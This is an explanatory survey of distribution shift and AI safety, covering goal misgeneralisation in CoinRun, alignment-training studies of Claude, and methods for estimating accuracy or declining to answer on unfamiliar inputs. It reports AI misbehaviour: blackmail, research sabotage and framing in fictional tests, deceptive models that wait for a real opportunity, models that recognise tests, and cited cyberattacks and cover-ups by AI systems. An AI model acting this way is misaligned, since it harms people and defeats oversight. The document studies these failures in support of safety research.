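Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, considers this the central difficulty in making the motives of advanced AI safe. In the essay's terms, a dangerous input is a situation in which an AI could succeed in acting against human control, and a safe input is one in which it could not. The argument has four steps:

1. People can limit what an AI is able to do, or they can rely on its motives. To the extent that they rely on its motives, they give it options that would be catastrophic if it took them.
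2. They cannot directly test whether the AI refuses a real option of this kind without risking the catastrophe.
3. If AIs caused a full loss of human control, nobody could correct the mistake and start again.
4. The refusal therefore has to carry over from safe inputs, where people can train and test the AI, to dangerous ones, and it has to do so the first time.

Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". It resembles the problem of worlds A and B. The training distribution contains only safe inputs, so an AI that would refuse every real opportunity and one that would seize the first can behave identically in training. A low average error is not enough, because a single error could be a disaster.

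The first success must also be followed by others, because more capable AIs and new kinds of power bring new dangerous inputs. If ten such steps each had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance of all ten going well would be about 60%. Carlsmith points out that the steps are not independent, because an early success is evidence that the method works and provides a trustworthy AI that can help with the next step.

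The argument does not show that failure is likely. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend would not commit murder given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. An AI also doesn't have to behave well on every dangerous input, only on those it actually meets.

Carlsmith gives five reasons why AI is a harder case. People may be unable to judge whether an AI's complicated actions are good. Even when they can judge, training may not reliably produce good actions, and users still find prompts that get current models to break their rules. Some safe inputs are not yet available, such as those that would show how a much more capable version of the AI behaves. The AI may deliberately mislead its testers. Researchers also understand little about how it reaches its decisions.

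Deliberate deception limits what any number of safe tests can show. Suppose a developer thinks an AI is 90% likely to be sound, 9% likely to have a flaw that appears in one safe test in twenty, and 1% likely to behave well only until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. After 100 tests without a failure, the probability of the flaw falls to 0.06% by Bayes' rule, but the probability of deception rises slightly, to 1.1%.

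### A coin that never moved

An AI can also have the wrong goal and still pass every test without deceiving anyone. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level, has to avoid obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right.

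Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with a coin at the end, and it learned to reach the end reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

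In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The difference is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent simply got further by avoiding obstacles. In one level, the coin lay in full view behind the agent while it kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

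The skill carried over because the obstacles differed from level to level. A memorised sequence of moves would have failed, so the network had to learn to avoid obstacles in general. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in all 100,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever goal is easier, for instance because it depends on simpler features. As with the cat and dog photos in which one pixel was always red, two rules fit the training data, but this time the network learned the wrong one.

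The agent might have learned to head for the wall next to the coin rather than to go right, since both wrong goals fitted the training levels. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward, which guides the choice of actions during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. These estimates were not discernibly different when a coin was visible. One training run had therefore produced two different mistakes about the goal, and neither affected performance on ordinary levels.

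### What moving the coin in training changed

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test, and more random levels helped further. The overlap guarantee may explain this. If 2% of the training levels come from the test distribution, the weight ratio r is at least 0.02, so enough training will reveal that an agent ignores the coin.

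In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. Overlap between training and test cannot explain its success in the first four fifths, where no training level had a coin. The agent extrapolated, presumably because running straight to the end missed some coins in training.

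Variation does not always work so well. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. The agents learned to go to the corner, and agents still relied on location unless the cheese's position varied over quite a large region during training.

Designers also have to vary the right feature. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

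Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy, a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. The method collected images, without any rewards, from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and produced two candidate goals that both fitted the training levels. A person chose the right goal from a pair of pictures, and the agent trained in the new levels with that goal. The agent then collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The method needed only one answer from a person, but the agent had to visit the new levels first, which developers cannot allow if the new situation contains a catastrophic option.

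### Training language models to refuse

Developers use alignment training to make a language model act as they intend. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far the effects of this training generalise in Anthropic's Claude models. Their main tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it worked on its own and could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then gave versions of the model different further training.

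| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

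The first set is the most obvious remedy, but it helped surprisingly little, even though every example showed an AI refusing a temptation very similar to those in the tests. The advice set looks much less like the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Yet it worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size.

The two kinds of training also differed on an automated audit that looked for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on test-like cases risky, since it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but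 in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. (The two models differ in other ways too.)

Giving advice alone does not explain the improvement. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples alone, though they do not fully understand the mechanism.

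They attribute the original misbehaviour to a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They believe that in other settings the model behaved as its pretraining text, including science fiction, suggested an AI would. It behaved worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

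What a model learns before alignment training can also determine how it generalises from that training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. The alignment examples were consistent with both sets of values, much as the CoinRun levels were consistent with both goals.

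Targeted training can also carry over to situations it did not cover. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, by improving scores on several benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Aiming at several benchmarks may have made narrow fixes less likely. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

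In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) judges that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues' results are consistent with this judgement, because their most obvious remedy generalised poorly and they needed many attempts to find better ones. Their experiments show that some training carries over from one safe input to another, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

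### Does gradual progress close the gap?

Some researchers expect the move to dangerous inputs to be manageable because it will be gradual. Developers can study misbehaviour in weaker AIs that are still easy to stop, and then extend each model's powers a little at a time. A difference between testing and use is also not enough to predict failure, since one has to explain why that difference would change the AI's behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent handled thousands of new obstacle layouts and failed only when the coin moved.

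Sceptics reply that many things may change within a short time. AIs may become more capable than any person, design their own successors and gain options that no earlier model had. Developers will notice some of these changes early and prepare for others, but some will probably surprise them. How much that matters depends on how many of their safeguards must hold. Suppose there are six, each with an independent 80% chance of surviving the surprises. The chance of staying safe is about 26% if all six must survive, but above 99.9% if any one is enough. The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because a single surprise could disable several safeguards together.

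Even if progress is gradual, an AI's first real opportunity to take control will differ decisively from the staged ones before it. Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better in tests. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative, at least about everyday tasks.

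An AI's first real opportunity to seize control is most worrying if the AI has been waiting for it. Otherwise it is one unfamiliar situation among many, and researchers can study similar changes on safe inputs, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they trained on advice and tested for blackmail. Carlsmith's plan addresses these two problems separately. Developers first get an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, then make sure that it is not faking, then study how its behaviour generalises until they can predict it on dangerous inputs, and finally give it instructions that forbid seizing control. Carlsmith considers ruling out faking the hardest of these steps. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

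Another objection is that "distribution shift" is too general to explain such failures. If an AI caused no catastrophe in training and causes one later, its situation has changed by definition. One could equally say that people commit crimes because they no longer live in the environment where their species evolved. On this view, the important cause is how the AI thinks and what it wants.

As the objection says, the term "distribution shift" does not identify a cause. A moved coin and a new arrangement of obstacles are both distribution shifts, but only one of them made the agent fail. The term still separates two problems with different remedies. If an AI already behaved badly in training and nobody noticed, developers need better ways to judge its behaviour. If training never included the relevant kind of situation, they need more varied training, or an AI that asks for help when a situation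 is unfamiliar. Neither remedy is enough for an AI that behaves well only while it has no chance of taking control. Developers would find no bad behaviour in training, and more varied safe inputs would still only present situations in which the AI could not take control.

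## Can failure be foreseen or noticed without labels from deployment?

Developers who cannot cover a new situation in training can still try to estimate how badly a model will do in it. Before any inputs from that situation exist, developers have only the model's scores on familiar data. Unlabelled inputs arrive once the model is in use, but the correct labels may come much later or never.

### Accuracy on the line

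A model's accuracy on familiar data can be a good guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out cases from its training distribution and on cases from a shifted one, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

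| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | New photos, collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photos | New photos, collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photos, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photos, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

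The line is straight on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues derive the line for two classes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. If the distance between the class averages changes by a factor α and the spread within each class by a factor γ, then

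probit(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(training accuracy).

If the classes move 30% closer together and their spread stays the same, the slope is 0.7. A model with 84.1% accuracy then falls to 75.8%, and one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%. The class averages may also move in another direction, but the proof requires that direction to be random and unrelated to the classifier. With many features, a random movement hardly affects a given classifier.

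An engineer can use such a line to rank models, but needs labelled target cases to find its slope. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found a partial solution. Whenever accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two neural networks agree also follows a line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. If the two lines coincide, the engineer can fit the agreement line from unlabelled inputs and use it to estimate accuracy.

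### When the line vanishes or turns down

For some shifts, Miller and colleagues found no useful line. Among models that recognised tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photos reduced R² to 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photos, R² was 0.93, as the Gaussian theory would suggest.

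The line can also slope downwards. Suppose a technician's mark on an X-ray matches the diagnosis in 90% of training films, while a shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis in 80% of both training and target films. A model follows the mark on a randomly chosen share w of films and the shadow on the rest. If the mark matches the diagnosis in a share q of the target films, the model's accuracy on them is wq + 0.8(1 − w).

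| Share of films on which the model follows the mark | Training accuracy (q = 90%) | Target accuracy if q = 85% | Target accuracy if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 82.5% | 45% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

The models with the highest training accuracy are still the best on the target when q is 85%, but they are the worst when the mark reverses its meaning. In that case, target accuracy falls by seven points for every point of training accuracy gained. The line relating training accuracy to target accuracy starts to slope downward when q drops below 80%, the point at which the mark becomes less reliable than the shadow. Models may therefore still rely on the mark even if the line slopes upward at today's hospitals, and nobody knows what q will be next year.

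Experiments on text show the same trade-off. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with IRM in nine settings, each with a shortcut that predicted the label in training. In every setting, ordinary training was more accurate on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but IRM was more accurate when the researchers inverted the shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

Downward lines also occur when nobody has deliberately constructed them. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, returned to the tissue images. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the familiar hospitals rose. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks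 together and kept only the versions with ten passes, which they think is why earlier studies had missed it. They found downward patterns of varying strength on four of five other data sets, including one of academic papers from different years. In such cases, an engineer who selects models by their accuracy on familiar data will discard the one that performs best on new data.

Two accuracies can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on a large part of it. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86 over all 71,433 test films, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. They had searched for a subset with a negative correlation, but they used separate models for the search and the final test, so the search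 alone doesn't explain the result. We can't infer from it how likely a future hospital is to send mainly films of that kind. On a set of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a negative correlation was only 6% of the test images.

Wrong labels in the training data are another cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region and label were spuriously correlated. When they corrupted many of the labels and let the networks memorise them all, the line sloped downwards. It sloped upwards when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the corrupted ones. The true signal cannot account for a wrong label, so a network has to memorise it using irrelevant features, which does little harm until those features change. In simulations with wrong labels,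 a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, so collecting more data of the same quality can make the problem worse.

### Reading accuracy off a model's confidence

Once unlabelled target inputs arrive, an engineer can see how confident the model is about them. The obvious estimate of accuracy is the average confidence, but neural networks are often too confident on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence. It has two steps:

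1. On labelled cases from the training distribution, find the threshold t for which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the model's error.
2. On the unlabelled target cases, measure the share with confidence below t. That share is the estimated error.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of held-out films, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of them. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 25% of the films from a new hospital, the estimated error there is 25%. The estimate is correct if the number of low-confidence films matches the number of mistakes, even if they are not the same films.

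The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after a standard adjustment of the confidences on training data. The disagreement method trains two networks and uses how often they disagree as the estimated error.

| Test | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| Satellite images | 12.84 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
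| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.46 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.11 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.14 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate in every row, but its errors were much larger when the categories included kinds of animal or object that were missing from training, which is when an engineer most needs an estimate. Newer methods have not settled the matter. *ALSA* (2025) compared methods on four sets of small photos. Two versions of its own method were each best on one set, thresholded confidence was best on another, and a different method was best on the last. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the problem to relying on the evaluated model's own outputs, which become biased under a shift, and adds a second, broadly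 trained model as a check.

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work for every kind of shift. Without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its target accuracy only if the training distribution and the target inputs together determine the target labels. Suppose, for example, that half of the training patients are ill, and that a pattern appears on the films of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A model that predicts illness whenever it finds the pattern misclassifies 20% of patients. At a new hospital, the share of films with the pattern falls from 60% to 36%.

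- Under label shift, illness has become rarer. The new share implies that 10% of patients are ill, and the model's error is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%.
- Under covariate shift, a film with the pattern still has a 25% chance of coming from a healthy patient, and a film without it a 12.5% chance of coming from an ill one. The error is 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%.

The unlabelled films are the same in both cases, so a method that is right in one must be wrong in the other. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on estimation still relies on strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

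Garg and colleagues proved that thresholded confidence works for a linear classifier with two features, an invariant one that fully determines the label and a spurious one. The proof assumes that only the strength of the spurious correlation changes and that the classifier gives the invariant feature some positive weight. If the invariant feature also takes a narrower range of values in the target data, the method overestimates accuracy.

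### Learners that may decline to answer

A doctor cannot use an estimate for a whole hospital to decide which films to recheck. In selective prediction, the predictor can decline individual cases and leave them to a person. A useful guarantee has to limit both mistakes and refusals, because the predictor could avoid all mistakes by declining every case, or all refusals by answering every case.

In 2020 Goldwasser and co-workers defined such a guarantee, called PQ-learning, for arbitrary covariate shift. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, describe it and give a faster method. The learner receives labelled cases from the training distribution S and unlabelled inputs from the target distribution T. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a predictor that

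- gives a wrong answer on at most a share ε of target cases, and
- declines at most a share ε of training cases.

S and T need not overlap at all, but the correct rule must be the same in both and must belong to a hypothesis class with finite VC dimension. Kalai and Kanade note that the learner needs both the unlabelled target inputs and the option to decline to predict.

The second limit applies to training cases because no learner can be guaranteed to answer most target cases. If S contains only adults and T only children, the learner may have to decline every case in T. In general, the share of target cases it declines is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of inputs. If 30% of next year's films show children and the rest are distributed as before, that distance is 0.3.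 With ε at 1%, the learner declines at most 31% of the films and makes mistakes on at most 1%.

The 1% is a share of all target films, including those the learner declines. If 90% of the target films show children and the learner declines 91% of all target films, it answers on the other 9%, and up to one in nine of those answers may be wrong.

Goldwasser and co-workers' method, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for other rules in the class that fit the training data but disagree with the classifier on target inputs, and declines to classify those inputs. In the cat and dog photos, one of these is the rule that reverses its answer for a yellow pixel, so Rejectron would have to decline every photo that has one. A richer class contains more such rules, so the method declines more inputs.

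Finding these rules can take a great deal of computation, because it requires a learner that tolerates arbitrary label noise. Kalai and Kanade's method only needs a learner that tolerates one-sided label noise, and they prove that no weaker learner would be enough. The method trains classifiers to tell target inputs from training inputs, separately for the cases labelled 0 and those labelled 1, and declines to classify those that clearly come from the target. Splitting the cases by label can make target and training inputs easier to separate. For example, suppose the class contains only straight lines through the origin of a plane, the training points are u and −u, and the target also includes v and −v. No line through the origin has both u and −u on one side and both v and −v on the other. But such a line gives opposite points opposite labels, so after the split each group has only one point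 from each pair, and a line can separate them.

### Accepting or refusing a whole sample

Klivans and co-workers proposed a different arrangement, called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner looks at the entire unlabelled target sample and either refuses it or returns a predictor with a guarantee. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard definition for the case where no rule in the class needs to be perfect. With high probability, two conditions must hold:

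- If the learner accepts, its target error is at most λ + opt + ε. Here λ is the joint error from the earlier bounds (the lowest combined training and target error of any one rule), and opt is the lowest training error of any rule.
- If the training and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Stavropoulos removes the term opt by training the predictor h on a different condition. For every rule f in the class, the rate at which h and f disagree on target inputs must be at most f's training error plus ε. One can check this without target labels. Now let f be the rule that achieves λ. When h is wrong on a target case, either f is wrong too or the two disagree, so

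err_T(h) ≤ err_T(f) + err_S(f) + ε = λ + ε.

If f has an error of 2% in training and 3% on the target, the guarantee is 5% plus ε.

This approach ends in a definite decision, whereas the divergence bound can exceed 100%. But accepting a sample does not establish anything about λ. If every label is reversed while the inputs stay the same, the learner must still accept, even though λ is then 1 and the guarantee allows any error rate.

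The definition also requires the learner to accept when nothing has changed, but lets it refuse after any change. It may therefore refuse a whole hospital's films because 30% of them show children, while a PQ-learner would answer most of the other 70%. Computation is another obstacle. For linear rules on Gaussian inputs with d features, the known method takes time of about d to the power 1/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent, which is d to the power 100 when ε is 0.1.

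### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers often use a simpler detector that learns what training inputs look like and flags anything else. Overlap between familiar and new inputs limits every such detector, even one designed with full knowledge of both. Its false-alarm rate on familiar inputs and its miss rate on new ones add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the distance between films of a new lung disease and ordinary films is 0.4, a detector that flags 5% of the ordinary films must miss at least 55% of the new ones.

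A real detector has no films of the new disease to learn from, so it may do far worse. Any detector that accepts some region of possible inputs will miss a new distribution that lies entirely inside that region. To exclude this case, the designer has to assume something about how new inputs will differ from the training data.

An unfamiliar input also does not always lead to a mistake. The network that Chapagai and colleagues trained on NIH films did better in Hanoi, where a detector that recognised foreign films would have flagged every one. A network can also fail on familiar inputs if a hospital redefines pneumonia, because the films look the same as before but the old labels are wrong.

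A model's confidence can nevertheless help identify likely mistakes. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. For models fine-tuned for chat, the probability the model gave its chosen answer was a poor estimate of the chance that the answer was right. But it still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this difference was clearer in more capable models. A threshold set using labelled questions can therefore help flag likely mistakes even when the probabilities are inaccurate.

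### Asking for help

Plaut assumes that training cannot cover everything and studies what an agent should do when it notices an unfamiliar situation. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every action and recover from the bad ones. Plaut uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent has two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 forever and the other 0 forever. The agent cannot tell which is which until it has tried one, and by then it can no longer switch.

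A mentor who can demonstrate the right action solves this problem. Plaut's main theorem covers agents that can never start again after a mistake. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks the mentor when its current state is far from every state it has experienced. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the regret (the total reward by which the agent falls short of the mentor) grow more slowly than T. If the number of questions were the square root of T, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so the share of steps with a question would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

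The theorem assumes what Plaut calls local generalisation. Under this assumption, the agent can transfer what it has learned to similar states, less reliably as they become less similar, and it can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut acknowledges that perfect measurement is unrealistic. The choice of similarity measure is also an inductive bias. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so an agent that compared images pixel by pixel would treat the new level as familiar and not ask for help.

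Plaut and co-workers tested the idea on the CoinRun agent that had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. When the agent asked for help, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. They compared the average reward that different rules for when to ask achieved with a given number of requests. Established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent was unsure of its next move did better, and so did asking with a fixed probability at every step.

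That last rule works because an agent that has missed the coin spends longer in the level, which makes it more likely to ask. By then it has already pursued the wrong goal for a while. This is harmless in CoinRun, but the rule would be much less useful if reaching the wall did permanent harm.

Language model agents can be cautious without a mentor by abandoning a risky task. Plaut reports a test of 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools. Instructions that listed when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The researchers had not yet compared these instructions with ones that urged care but didn't mention quitting, so the option to quit may not be what helped.

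One person can answer only so many agents' requests for help, and may answer too slowly. Plaut therefore wants agents to do nothing, or something known to be safe, until help arrives. An agent with bad motives might also avoid asking. Plaut replies that the method is meant as part of training, to produce an agent that is unsure of its goal and so has a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch an agent that is already hostile.

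The mentor must also know what to do, because the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, even where the mentor is wrong. A surgeon who supervises a robot has usually seen similar patients before, but in a situation that is new to everyone, the mentor has to extrapolate too.

A second theorem, by Liaw and Plaut, needs no mentor. At each step the agent either acts or falls back on a safe option with a reward of 0. The theorem assumes that acting is worthwhile in the most familiar state and that the reward changes only gradually with distance from it. If the reward is 1 there and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, acting does no harm within half a unit and loses at most 1 at a full unit. The agent can therefore explore outwards while keeping its losses small. The proof also requires the states to be independent draws from a single distribution, which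 an agent in a changing world cannot count on. The agent also cannot count on the reward changing gradually, because its next step may be irreversible.
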